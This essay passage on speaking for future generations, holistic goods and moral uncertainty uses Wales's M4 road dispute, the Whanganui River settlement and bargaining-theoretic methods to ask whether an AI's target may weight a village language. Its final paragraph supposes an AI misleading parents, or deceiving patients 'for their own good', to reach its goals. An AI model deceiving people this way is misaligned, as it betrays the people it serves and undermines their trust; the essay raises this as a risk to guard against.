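Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, and the Welsh Government appointed Sophie Howe as the first commissioner. She advised public bodies but could not block their decisions. The Act covers cultural as well as economic, social and environmental well-being, so a commissioner could use it to speak about the Welsh language, though Howe's best-known intervention was about a road.

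The Welsh government wanted to relieve congestion on the M4 by building 23 kilometres of new motorway south of Newport, across wetlands called the Gwent Levels. Howe (2017), in *Summary Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, told the public inquiry that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and that there were better ways to spend £1 billion. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reports that the government, which had appointed Howe, used its closing submission to call her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted".

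After 83 days of hearings, the inspector found a "compelling case" for the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019. The journalist Liz Fisher considers Howe's intervention a major factor in his decision, but his own explanation gives that claim little support. In *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, Drakeford (2019) gave two reasons and treated each as sufficient. The first was that his cabinet had decided in April that the road cost too much, so there was no point in forcing people to sell their land for it. The second was that he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Levels, and he would have refused the road for that reason even if the money had been available. He didn't mention Howe, and he mentioned the duties in the Future Generations Act only to say that refusing the road wouldn't breach them.

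Howe may have changed his mind, or his colleagues' minds, before he wrote the letter. She had published a report attacking the government's transport policy in September 2018, and ministers could have absorbed her arguments without crediting her. But they also had other reasons to reconsider, because the estimated cost had risen well above £1 billion and the government had declared a climate emergency only weeks before the decision. Howe welcomed the decision, but within weeks she had arranged a meeting with the government about what Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, calls fundamental differences over how to interpret the legislation. So the government had dropped the road without accepting her reading of the Act.

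People who cared about future generations may have had reason to support the road. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) explains that the inspector expected new land and ditches to more than make up for the damage, leaving the Levels larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term than before. If he was right, later generations could have had both the motorway and the wetlands. But Drakeford expected permanent harm to the historic landscape. An advocate for the people of 2100 would have had to decide whom to believe and how to weigh a shorter journey against an undisturbed landscape.

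### Speaking without permission

A representative normally gets her authority from the people she represents, and they can dismiss her if she does the job badly. Voters can replace a member of parliament, and clients can replace a lawyer. Future people couldn't choose Howe, and most will be born too late to complain to her.

Which people a commissioner for future generations speaks for depends partly on the decisions the commissioner advises on. A motorway changes where people live and work, and so whom they meet and have children with. A century after one was built in Wales, the people alive there would probably be different individuals from those who would have been alive without it. Few of them could say that the decision had made their own lives worse, since otherwise they wouldn't have been born. A welfarist can still compare how well off people would be in each case, whoever they turned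 out to be. But the commissioner would then be giving advice about how good two futures are, rather than passing on anyone's instructions.

The usual substitute for consent is authority from living people. A parliament creates the office, appoints its holder and receives reports. This makes the appointment legal, but the authority comes from the same electorate whose neglect of the future the office is supposed to correct. That electorate's representatives can also withdraw the authority, as they did in Israel and, in part, in Hungary. Writing the office into a constitution would protect it better but make its holder less accountable to anyone.

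Professional standards can partly justify letting a guardian speak for others. The Israeli law told the commissioner to be guided "purely by professional considerations", and his opinions had to be detailed and include comparative research, so critics could check his reasoning. But experts are much better at determining what a policy will do than at judging what later people should be willing to give up for it. Another approach is to give the office-holder very little power, since an adviser who can only make arguments needs less permission than someone who can delay a law. It can then be hard to tell whether the adviser made any difference, as in the case of the Welsh road.

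An advocate is safest defending things that almost anyone will need. Howe described herself as the guardian of "the ability of future generations to meet their needs", which is narrower than everything they might want. Nearly everyone born in 2100 will need clean water, whatever they believe, so an advocate who defends the water supply has little room to add her own tastes. Advocating for a language is much harder, because later people's wishes about it depend partly on whether it survives. The advocate has to choose which possible future people to speak for, and her own feelings about languages could easily determine that choice.

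The danger is that listeners will mistake the office-holder's own values for the wishes of people who can't contradict her. One test would be to give the same evidence to two office-holders from different professions. If an environmental lawyer opposed a road for the sake of people in 2100 and a pensions economist supported it for their sake, at least some of the advice would reflect the advisers' own values. Howe seems to have been aware of the problem, since she wrote in a later letter to the inquiry that she was addressing the Act's duties "independent of any preference or view" about the M4. But the letter supplemented evidence in which she had already argued against the road, so listeners could hardly be expected to separate her advice on the duties from her view of the road.

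### Testing a seat in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether a spokesperson changes what a group chooses by letting people play for real money that a later group may inherit. The results need careful reading. Suppose groups of three vote on whether to take more money now or leave more for the later players, and that each member independently votes to leave more with probability $p$. The chance that a majority does so is

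$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

Now suppose the experimenter instructs one member of each group to vote for the later players. Only one of the other two has to agree, so the chance becomes

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

| Chance that an ordinary member votes to leave more | Groups that leave more, no spokesperson | Groups that leave more, one spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 40% | 35% | 64% |
| 60% | 65% | 84% |

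If each ordinary member has a 40% chance of voting to protect the later players, the spokesperson's vote alone nearly doubles the share of groups that protect them. To find out whether she also persuades people, an experimenter has to compare the votes of the two ordinary members with the votes of people in groups that have no spokesperson. This matters because most real offices of this kind can speak but not vote. If the laboratory effect came entirely from her vote, we could learn very little from it about an adviser like Howe.

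A binding vote can sometimes protect the future without a spokesperson. If four of five households want to leave enough of a shared wood standing for their children, but the fifth would cut down all it could, the four may achieve nothing by restraining only themselves. A majority vote to limit everyone's cutting would save the wood. This works only if most people already care, so it wouldn't save a language that everyone is content to lose.

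A spokesperson in a game also has a much easier job than a commissioner, because she knows that the later players want more money, and those players will turn up and receive it. Experiments of this kind cannot test whether someone has represented a river well.

### A river with two guardians

Whanganui iwi, a Māori people of New Zealand, understand the Whanganui River as an ancestor. They petitioned Parliament about it from the nineteenth century on. Between 1938 and 1962 they fought one of the longest cases in the country's legal history. English law forced them to claim title to the riverbed, although they cared about the river as a whole.

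The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the Whanganui iwi's claims over the river. It recognizes the river as a living whole, from the mountains to the sea, including all its "physical and metaphysical elements", and as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's human face. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and they appoint both jointly. Finlayson and Albert (2017) announced in *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* that Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira would be the first to hold the office. Gerrard Albert, who chaired the iwi's river trust, told the Whanganui Chronicle that "someone's actually got to speak for this legal person."

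The guardians can't ask the river for permission, but they are still accountable. They must act in its interests and consistently with four intrinsic values, one of which is the saying "I am the River and the River is me". They must report to the iwi and hapū (smaller kin groups) who have interests in the river, and the Auditor-General audits them. The Act also limits the damage a bad guardian could do. Under New Zealand's planning law, officials normally disregard a project's effects on anyone who has approved it in writing, but they must still consider its effects on the river even if the guardians approve it.

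Their powers over the water are much weaker than the words "legal person" might suggest. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert it, although they may have a say over the use of the riverbed. Officials who make decisions about the river under certain laws must consider its status and values and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. Existing permits stayed in force. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that diverting the river's headwaters for a power scheme distressed Whanganui iwi and, in their view, violated their customs, but making the river a legal person did not return the diverted water.

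Reynecke calls the result "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality allowed the Crown to sidestep Māori claims to power, property and sovereignty. That criticism seems right about water rights, but it may underrate what officials now have to consider. Albert argued in the *Chronicle* that nobody can dismiss the river's status as irrelevant any more. Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024), in *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*, think that writers have paid too much attention to personhood and too little to practice. They study the revival of the port at Whanganui and the group that prepares a strategy for the river, whose members include iwi, councils, an energy company and conservationists. The most definite change so far is that the Crown's parts of the riverbed now belong to Te Awa Tupua, and nobody may sell them. But Parliament made that change, so the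 guardians didn't have to argue for it.

### Whose good does a guardian defend?

A welfarist can accept a commissioner for future generations, because future people will have lives that go well or badly and a target that left them out would not count everyone's welfare. A river is a harder case, but a welfarist can regard its personhood as a useful legal device. Community Law compares it to the legal identity of a company, which is separate from the identities of its shareholders. A company doesn't suffer when it loses money, and the river's legal status might likewise exist only to protect the people who depend on it and love it.

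That reading is incomplete, because the guardians' duty to promote the river's health would still apply if every living person stopped caring about it, at least until Parliament repealed the Act. In that respect the duty works like a holistic term. But Whanganui iwi don't describe the river as a good that exists apart from them. They say that they are the river and the river is them, so asking whether its health matters for its own sake or for theirs assumes a separation they reject. The distinction between individual welfare and holistic goods still helps us work out what a target can register, but it may not be a neutral way to describe what the iwi believe.

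A tradition would be harder to represent than a river. Scientists can measure whether a river is running dry, and most people would agree that this is bad for it, if anything can be. Traditions change all the time, and their members may disagree about whether a change is decay or the tradition's best hope. A guardian of Santa Clara's culture would have had to take sides in the dispute over Julia Martinez's children.

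A commissioner for future villagers and a guardian of the village language would therefore give different advice. The commissioner would ask whether the grandchildren will be better off if they grow up speaking the language. In the example they won't be, so she should leave the decision to the parents, and perhaps recommend good recordings in case someone wants them later. Only a guardian appointed for the language would have to oppose the parents. New Zealand's law doesn't show where such a guardian could get the authority. Whanganui iwi demanded recognition for their river for more than a century, and they help choose the people who speak for it. Nobody in the village has asked for a guardian, so outsiders alone would have to choose one.

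## Giving holistic theories weight under moral uncertainty

An outsider who considers speaking for the language may doubt that it has any value beyond its value to its speakers. She doesn't have to settle that before she acts. She can give some probability to the theory that it has such value, as someone deciding whether to take a coat gives some probability to rain. Philosophers call her situation moral uncertainty, and they call her degree of belief in a theory her *credence* in it.

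Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.8 in a welfarist theory and 0.2 in a holistic theory that counts welfare in the same way but adds 10 units for a living language. For the three speakers, letting the language go is better by 3 units under the welfarist theory (153 against 150), while keeping it is better by 7 under the holistic theory (160 against 153). The credences are invented, but they show where the main methods differ.

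### From the favourite theory to the expected value

The simplest method is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. For the designer this is welfarism, so she would not preserve the language. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that the result depends on how finely she divides theories. If she splits welfarism into five versions that differ only in rare cases, each might get a credence of 0.16. Holism, at 0.2, would then have the highest credence, and she would have to preserve the language despite being 80% confident that she should not.

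Defenders of the method have suggested treating two theories as one only if they agree on every choice the person will face. But then nearly every theory gets a tiny credence. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 kinds of prioritarianism would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 recommended against it.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem, since letting the language disappear has an 80% chance of being right however the designer divides welfarism into separate theories. But this method ignores the stakes. It would give the same answer even if the choice were trivial under the welfarist theory and catastrophic under the holistic one.

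MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximize expected choiceworthiness when theories are comparable. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. The designer multiplies what is at stake on each theory by her credence in that theory:

$$0.8 \times 3 = 2.4 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$$

The language goes, but it would stay if her credence in holism rose above 0.3.

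Their main argument is that we already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and people often can't tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. In one of their examples, a woman is unsure whether chickens are persons, but doesn't know whether her uncertainty is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. The designer may likewise not know whether her unease about the language comes from doubts about how the grandchildren will fare or about what a language is worth. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide.

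The method also has a consequence that people who are only slightly drawn to holism may not expect. If $W$ is total welfare and $L$ is 1 when the language is alive, then

$$0.8\,W + 0.2\,(W + 10L) = W + 2L$$

A 20% credence therefore has the same effect as a holistic term of 2, and it conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. The designer could keep the language, making everyone worse off, because of a theory she thinks is probably false.

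### The missing common unit

All of this assumes that a unit means the same on both theories. Suppose we double every score on the holistic theory, so that a living language counts for 20 and each unit of welfare for 2. The theory still ranks every option and gamble as before, but it now favours keeping the language by 14, and $0.2 \times 14 = 2.8$ is more than 2.4. The verdict reverses once a holistic unit counts for more than about 1.71 welfarist units.

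The rankings don't show which scale is right. A holist might care about people as much as a welfarist does and also care about languages, or might care less about people to make room for languages. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same puzzle about prioritarianism, which could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse-off or with reduced concern for the better-off.

The designer's two theories agree about every choice in which no language is at stake, so she has a good reason to use a single unit for both. This doesn't work for theories that also disagree about welfare. Suppose a utilitarian measures a life by its length in years and a prioritarian by the square root of that length, and a drug would give someone nine more years. The utilitarian gain is 9 at any age. The prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16} = 1$ for a person aged 16 and $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54,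 for a person aged 64. Setting the two theories' gains equal therefore makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

### Giving each theory equal influence

When theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues want a method that gives each theory "equal say", so that its influence depends only on how credible it is. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling theories so that their best options all get one score and their worst options all get another. MacAskill and colleagues instead rescale theories to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean.

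With only two options, both methods turn the gap of 3 and the gap of 7 into gaps of the same size. The theory with the higher credence then determines the choice, by 0.8 to 0.2, and the language is lost. It would be lost even if the holistic theory valued it at a billion units. This is a serious drawback of avoiding comparisons between theories, because the designer loses all the information about stakes that made expected choiceworthiness attractive.

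Rescaling also lets hopeless options affect the result, as the option of abandoning the village did for the three households. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine an official who awards charitable grants. A theory that gives weight to animals scores cash for the poor at 10 and leaflets promoting veganism at 20. Then someone applies for a grant to inject rats with random chemicals, which the theory scores at −50. Nobody would fund this, but under Lockhart's method the theory's range grows from 10 to 70, so its preference for leaflets over cash counts a seventh as much as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among serious contenders, leaving out any option that is worse than some other option on at least one theory and better on none.

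### Delegates who can trade

Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched a different approach, the moral parliament, which he offered as a metaphor rather than an exact solution. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so the designer's parliament has 80 welfarists and 20 holists. Under the rule Newberry and Ord prefer, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The delegates can make deals before they vote, and even a large majority has a reason to do so because the minority might win.

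If the parliament is deciding only on the language, the holists have nothing to offer. But suppose it must also decide whether to build a clinic on the site of the village's old meeting house. The welfarists favour the clinic by 20 units. The holists count the same gain in health but value the house slightly more, so they favour keeping the house by 2 units. The table shows how much better each combination of decisions is for each group than that group's worst combination.

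| | Welfarists | Holists |
|---|---|---|
| Language goes, clinic built | 23 | 0 |
| Language stays, clinic built | 20 | 7 |
| Language goes, house stays | 3 | 2 |
| Language stays, house stays | 0 | 9 |
| No deal, a separate vote on each | 18.4 | 1.8 |

Without a deal, each group has its usual chance of winning each vote, which gives the welfarists an expected $0.8 \times 23 = 18.4$ units and the holists $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$. Both do better if the welfarists vote to keep the language and the holists vote for the clinic. The welfarists give up an 80% chance of 3 units and raise their chance of getting the clinic by 20 percentage points, which benefits them if the clinic is worth more than 12 units to them.

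Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, but that the option with the most votes then wins, because a real lottery could select an option that almost nobody supports. The language survives because the welfarist delegates don't know that they could have won both votes outright. The delegates are imaginary, so misleading them harms nobody, but it is odd that the fate of a real language depends on their ignorance.

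Under expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, the designer would build the clinic and let the language go, because adding a second decision doesn't change the sums for the first. Equalizing the spread of the two theories' scores across all four combinations does save the language. The welfarist scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 10.1, and the holistic scores about 3.6. Letting the language go then counts for $0.8 \times 3/10.1$, or 0.24, while keeping it counts for $0.2 \times 7/3.6$, or 0.39. So the language can benefit from the welfarists' greater interest in the clinic even without an imagined negotiation.

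### Where bargaining starts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise with a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option that maximizes

$$(W - d_W)^{0.8}\,(H - d_H)^{0.2}$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the option's scores on the two theories, and $d_W$ and $d_H$ are the scores if the parties fail to agree. Doubling all the scores on one theory doesn't change which option wins, so the method needs no common unit. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't matter either.

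Suppose only the language is at stake and failure to agree would give each theory its worst outcome. If $p$ is the chance of letting the language go, the solution maximizes $(3p)^{0.8}(7(1-p))^{0.2}$. The maximum is at $p = 0.8$ whatever numbers replace 3 and 7, so the solution is a lottery with a 20% chance of keeping the language. If the clinic is included and failure to agree would still give each theory its worst outcome, the solution is to keep the language and build the clinic. If failure to agree instead leads to the two separate votes, the solution is a lottery that always builds the clinic but has only about a 51% chance of keeping the language.

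In a real negotiation, what happens if talks fail is a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so someone has to choose this fallback. By choosing a different one, the designer can change the language's chances without changing her credences or anything about the village.

She also has to choose which decisions to combine. If she considers the language and the clinic separately, the holists can't trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), concludes more mildly that it is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

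Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, answer that a single choice should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at the time. Nobody can plan a whole lifetime at once, but most people can consider a language and a clinic together. An AI might be able to consider thousands of decisions together, but that wouldn't necessarily help the language, because if the holists cared far more about some ancient city, they might use all their bargaining power on the city.

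Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a marketplace in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. They note that some philanthropists already divide billions of dollars roughly this way, including the funders of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. Someone who is 60% confident in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% confident in a theory on which the reverse is true, would maximize it by giving every dollar to deworming.

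A fifth of the budget might pay for good recordings of a language, but it might do nothing to keep people speaking it, since a language nursery that closes after one year of five may produce no speakers. In that case, the holists could agree to spend their share on something both groups value.

When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead. They leave open whether the person choosing should actually draw lots or just take the option most likely to win. One of the three finds drawing lots plausible even when a life is at stake, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

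### Enormous stakes and rival holisms

Suppose the designer has a credence of one in a thousand in a theory on which a language is worth 10,000 units. The theory's expected contribution is about 10, while the welfarist gain is still about 3, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors keeping the language. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting an improbable theory decide a choice because its stakes are so high. Defenders of holistic goods should be wary of relying on this argument, because someone else can always propose a theory with higher stakes. For example, there are about $10^{19}$ insects alive, so even a very small credence that insects suffer could outweigh all the designer's views about languages.

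Equalizing spreads and bargaining both resist fanaticism, since multiplying a theory's scores by a million doesn't increase its influence. Newberry and Ord concede that this resistance has a drawback. Nick Beckstead has shown, for uncertainty about facts, that any rule that avoids fanaticism either gives up large gains far too readily to avoid small risks or ranks options in a circle. The parliament can produce circular rankings, just as majority voting can.

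Holistic theories may also disagree with each other, as they could have at Santa Clara. If half of the designer's 0.2 credence in holism belongs to a theory that values a community's freedom to abandon its traditions, that theory may support the same choice as welfarism in the village. The case for keeping the language then falls to $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$, against at least $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ for the alternative.

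How she divides her credence matters too. If she gave ten theories equal credence and nine happened to be versions of holism, she would be 90% confident in holism.

### Rewarding those who threaten harm

Bargaining has a more dangerous weakness, which Yudkowsky's note on Arbital describes in explaining Cederborg's warning about malicious minorities. It arises when the parties know that, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one of them will become dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. Without a deal, the other 99% can expect

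$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse for them than a future worth nothing. They would therefore gain by letting the 1% use every resource in return for not creating the hell. How much the 1% would actually get depends on the bargaining rule, but from this starting point they could get everything. The 1% needn't be bluffing, since their power comes from really wanting to do the harm.

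A moral theory can likewise get a better deal only because it would do more damage if put into practice. Suppose a harsh holism, with a credence of 1%, would forbid anyone to leave the village, leaving the villagers 300 units worse off. If the only alternative to a deal is a lottery weighted by credence, the welfarists can expect $0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 300 = -0.03$, so they would rather concede the language and end up at 0. A gentle holism with the same credence would keep the language but let people leave. The welfarists could then expect 2.97 without a deal and would have no reason to concede anything.

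Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might overlook the point, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

Newberry and Ord don't call their voting rule "random dictator" because the delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. Cederborg's objection still applies, because the lottery determines what each side stands to lose if bargaining fails. The lottery tickets that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose have the same problem. Their division of resources does too, if a hundredth of the resources can do a hundred times as much harm as it can do good.

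If bargaining started from what would happen if nobody acted, threats would bring no reward. But the village language dies if nobody acts, so this starting point favours the welfarists. The meeting house stays if nobody acts, so the welfarists need the holists' agreement to build the clinic, and the holists could ask for the language to be saved in return. However, even a theory with a credence of one in a thousand could block the clinic in the same way.

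### Whose credences?

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether to use the credences a person actually has or those the evidence would justify. The difference may not matter much for a private decision, but for an AI that affects a whole village, someone has to decide whose credences to use, and that choice can change the outcome. A designer with a credence of 0.4 in holism would keep the language, since $0.4 \times 7$ is more than $0.6 \times 3$. If the three speakers give holism no credence and she averages all four credences, the result is 0.1, which is too low to keep the language.

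Using justified credences would avoid counting how many people hold each view, but philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about holistic goods, so it is hard to say what the evidence justifies. The designer may also have no insight that the speakers lack. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) connects research on moral uncertainty with the question of which laws a state can justify to its citizens. The designer's case raises a similar difficulty. Even if 0.4 is a reasonable credence for her to hold, that doesn't make it legitimate for her to act on it at the expense of people who reasonably hold a lower one.

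## Whether anyone may add a holistic good to the target

Suppose the designer gives the language a weight of its own anyway, and the AI starts paying for language lessons with money that would have gone to a clinic. Three villagers object. A mother says she knows better than the designer what is good for her family. A shopkeeper says nobody should spend the village's money on their own idea of what is worthwhile. A teacher who loves the language asks who put the designer in charge.

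The mother objects to paternalism, the shopkeeper to perfectionism, and the teacher to arbitrary power. People often conflate these objections, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

### Acting for the language's sake

The mother's complaint is the weakest, at least as she puts it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for treating someone paternalistically: you interfere with her liberty or autonomy, you do so without her consent, and you do so only because you believe it will promote her own welfare, interests or values. The designer may have met the first two conditions, but if she acted for the language's sake, she hasn't met the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a similar point: a government that supports science and art because it ought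 to promote excellence, whether or not this improves its citizens' lives, needn't assume that anyone is choosing badly.

Real motives are usually mixed. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, points out that people who act together may have different reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether their action is paternalistic. Half of a design team might want to save the language for its own sake, while the other half thinks the villagers will be grateful one day. The mother would have a fair complaint against the second half.

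But the first half doesn't amount to treating the mother any better. Someone who overrides her for her own good has failed by his own standard if her life goes worse, and she can show him that it has. A designer who overrides her for the sake of the language can agree that she is worse off and continue anyway.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Many philosophers side with the shopkeeper because they think a state should be neutral between people's ideas of a good life. They define neutrality in different ways, several of which are set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism. If the state may promote a good only when the people under its authority consent, the language gets no weight, because no villager consents. If a consensus in society is enough, the result depends on which society counts, since the whole country, of which the village is a tiny part,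 might agree that small languages should survive. If the state may not appeal to any view of the good that reasonable people dispute, the language again gets no weight, because reasonable people doubt that a language has value of its own.

John Rawls applied neutrality mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice. *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (Hume, 2024) reports that Jonathan Quong extends it to everyday decisions, such as where to build a park or a school. On Quong's view, public spending on a language needs a reason that citizens can accept whatever they think a good life is, and a majority vote can't replace that reason. These arguments are about states, so they don't automatically apply to an AI company. But if the company's system shaped people's choices as much as a law does, it is hard to see why the company should need less justification than a parliament,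 which voters can at least remove.

Quong objects to perfectionist policies partly because he thinks they treat citizens as unable to run their own lives. He makes an exception for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. People can rationally hold back when they can't be sure others will contribute, so taxing everyone to provide such a good needn't insult anybody. Quong doubts that the arts qualify, because galleries and opera houses can charge at the door. Hume replies that private benefits can produce a shared one. For example, cheaper trains mostly help people who live near stations, but they also give everyone cleaner air.

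Quong's concession fits a language better than it fits opera, because although a school can charge for lessons, nobody can charge people for having neighbours who speak the language. If every parent wanted the language to continue but waited for the others to act, even Quong might accept a tax to fund a shared nursery. This argument doesn't apply to the original village, where no one is waiting for others to act.

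Thomas Nagel, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Liberal Arts* (2026), argues that reasonable people can agree that some things are good in themselves without agreeing on which things those are. He thinks this is enough to justify ordinary tax support for a society's effort to identify them. By that reasoning, an AI project could justify a budget for finding out which practices matter, but not giving one particular language a weight of 10 in its target.

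### Advice to programmers we disagree with

The teacher's complaint is close to Yudkowsky's reasons for not writing a list of principles into an AI. He imagines human motives as 245 terms in a utility function and supposes that the programmers copy the first ten. Even if they copied those perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235 and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Arbital makes the same point with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which has more than 25 entries and is surely still incomplete.

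This is a very good argument against a target that consists only of a list. It is much weaker against adding a single term to a target that already includes everything people want, because a weight of 10 for the language leaves the rest of the sum in place. The argument gets somewhat stronger as more terms are added. A target with terms for languages but none for crafts or rituals would keep moving resources towards the goods its designers happened to think of.

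Yudkowsky's other argument is about authority. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless. The only advice they might take is advice we would also accept from them, which he thinks would amount to coherent extrapolated volition. He concludes that he has to follow this advice himself. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

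A designer who wants every small language to survive could apply the same test by imagining a colleague who is just as certain that everybody should speak one sacred language. If she would want him to leave his conviction out of the AI, she has a strong reason to leave hers out too.

However, the test also applies to welfarists. Someone who believes that languages matter in themselves would advise a utilitarian programmer not to build in the assumption that only individuals count. A target that counts only individuals is therefore also a substantive moral choice, and Yudkowsky accepts that even handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The philosopher George Sher makes the related point that governments influence what their citizens want whether or not they mean to. Similarly, an AI whose target has no term for languages will still affect which languages people use.

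The two choices may still differ in how presumptuous they are, but it matters more whether people can change the target later. A sum of welfare that nobody could revise would impose its designers' philosophy just as much as a permanent weight for languages would. A procedure that starts from individuals but lets them add such a weight imposes much less.

The designer also owes people an explanation. Some perfectionists argue that a state can favour a sound ideal and still respect its citizens, as long as it gives them valid reasons for what it does. A designer who adds a secret weight to an AI's objective gives people no such reasons. The teacher could therefore object to the weight even though she agrees with the designer about the language.

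### A culture held in trust

Joseph Raz gives the best-known argument for letting governments support valuable ways of life. He thinks people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and he warns that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture". Many options depend on other people keeping up a practice. For example, nobody can earn a living as a storyteller in a language nobody else understands. To protect autonomy, a government may therefore have to support the practice as well as the storyteller.

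But an adequate range doesn't have to include every option. A village child who speaks the majority language has plenty of worthwhile options, so Raz's argument doesn't require anyone to preserve the old language for her. This fits his humanistic principle that things are valuable for what they contribute to human life.

Ronald Dworkin's argument seems more promising for the language. He denied that a government may assume it is more worthwhile to look at a Titian than to watch football on television, but still defended public funding for the arts. He thought the arts maintain a shared cultural structure, which he compared to a language that can become richer or poorer. In his view, this structure adds complexity and depth to the lives open to people, so they benefit from it even if they never enter a gallery. He argued that we should regard ourselves as its trustees and protect it for those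 who come after us.

But the beneficiaries of Dworkin's trust are people. The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) classes him as an instrumentalist, someone who thinks the state should confine itself to justice rather than promote human flourishing. On this reading, a designer who borrowed his argument would be counting benefits to later generations, not adding a holistic term. The argument also doesn't protect any particular language. A trustee can replace one company's shares with another's, and Dworkin's trustees may likewise have done their job if the villagers' descendants inherit a rich literature in the majority language.

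The argument is slightly less neutral than it sounds. Suppose people in two hundred years have a much simpler culture and are perfectly content with it. Dworkin has to say they are missing something, although they don't think so. Hume allows that his appeal to complexity and depth may depend on a contested view of the good life. If it does, the argument rests on benefits to individuals, but benefits judged by a standard they may reject.

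Hume's alternative is cultural literacy, the ability to understand people who live differently, which he thinks all citizens have an interest in. Films and songs in the village language could give the neighbours some of that. But Hume also asks whether a policy achieves its stated aim effectively compared with the alternatives, because if it doesn't, there is reason to doubt that the aim is sincere. Subtitled films would teach the neighbours about the village for much less money than it would take to persuade every household to keep speaking the language. A designer who said she wanted to keep the language spoken for the sake of cultural literacy would probably have another reason.

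In his later work, Dworkin wrote that people's surroundings should arise from "the decisions of millions of people with the freedom to make their own choices", not from majorities imposing theirs. The parents' decision to drop the language is a small example of such individual choices.

### Four ways to add the language

The objections don't apply equally to every way of including the language. Suppose the village has ten households. In one case, each would gain 3 units from losing the language, for a total of 30. In the other, seven would gain 3 each and three would lose 5 each, so the net gain is only 6.

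| What the designer adds | All ten prefer the loss | Seven prefer the loss, three oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The language goes | The language goes |
| A weight of 10 | It goes, since 30 is more than 10 | It stays, since 10 is more than 6 |
| A rule that it must survive | It stays, whatever the cost | It stays, whatever the seven would gain |
| A representative who can only argue | It probably goes, after a debate | It could go either way |
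| A term only if people would endorse one on reflection | It goes, unless reflection changes their minds | It depends on whether they would come to agree |

A moderate weight makes the most difference when people are divided. It then works like extra votes for the three households that want the language to stay, and because they want this, it doesn't make everyone worse off. In the unanimous village, the weight would have to be more than 30 to save the language, and every household would be worse off.

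A weight also gives the AI a motive to mislead parents, for example by exaggerating how much bilingual children gain. *Position* similarly warns that a system trained to produce good outcomes may discover that false confidence makes patients stick to their treatment, and learn to deceive them for their own good. An AI with a weight for languages would therefore need the paper's strict limit on lying.

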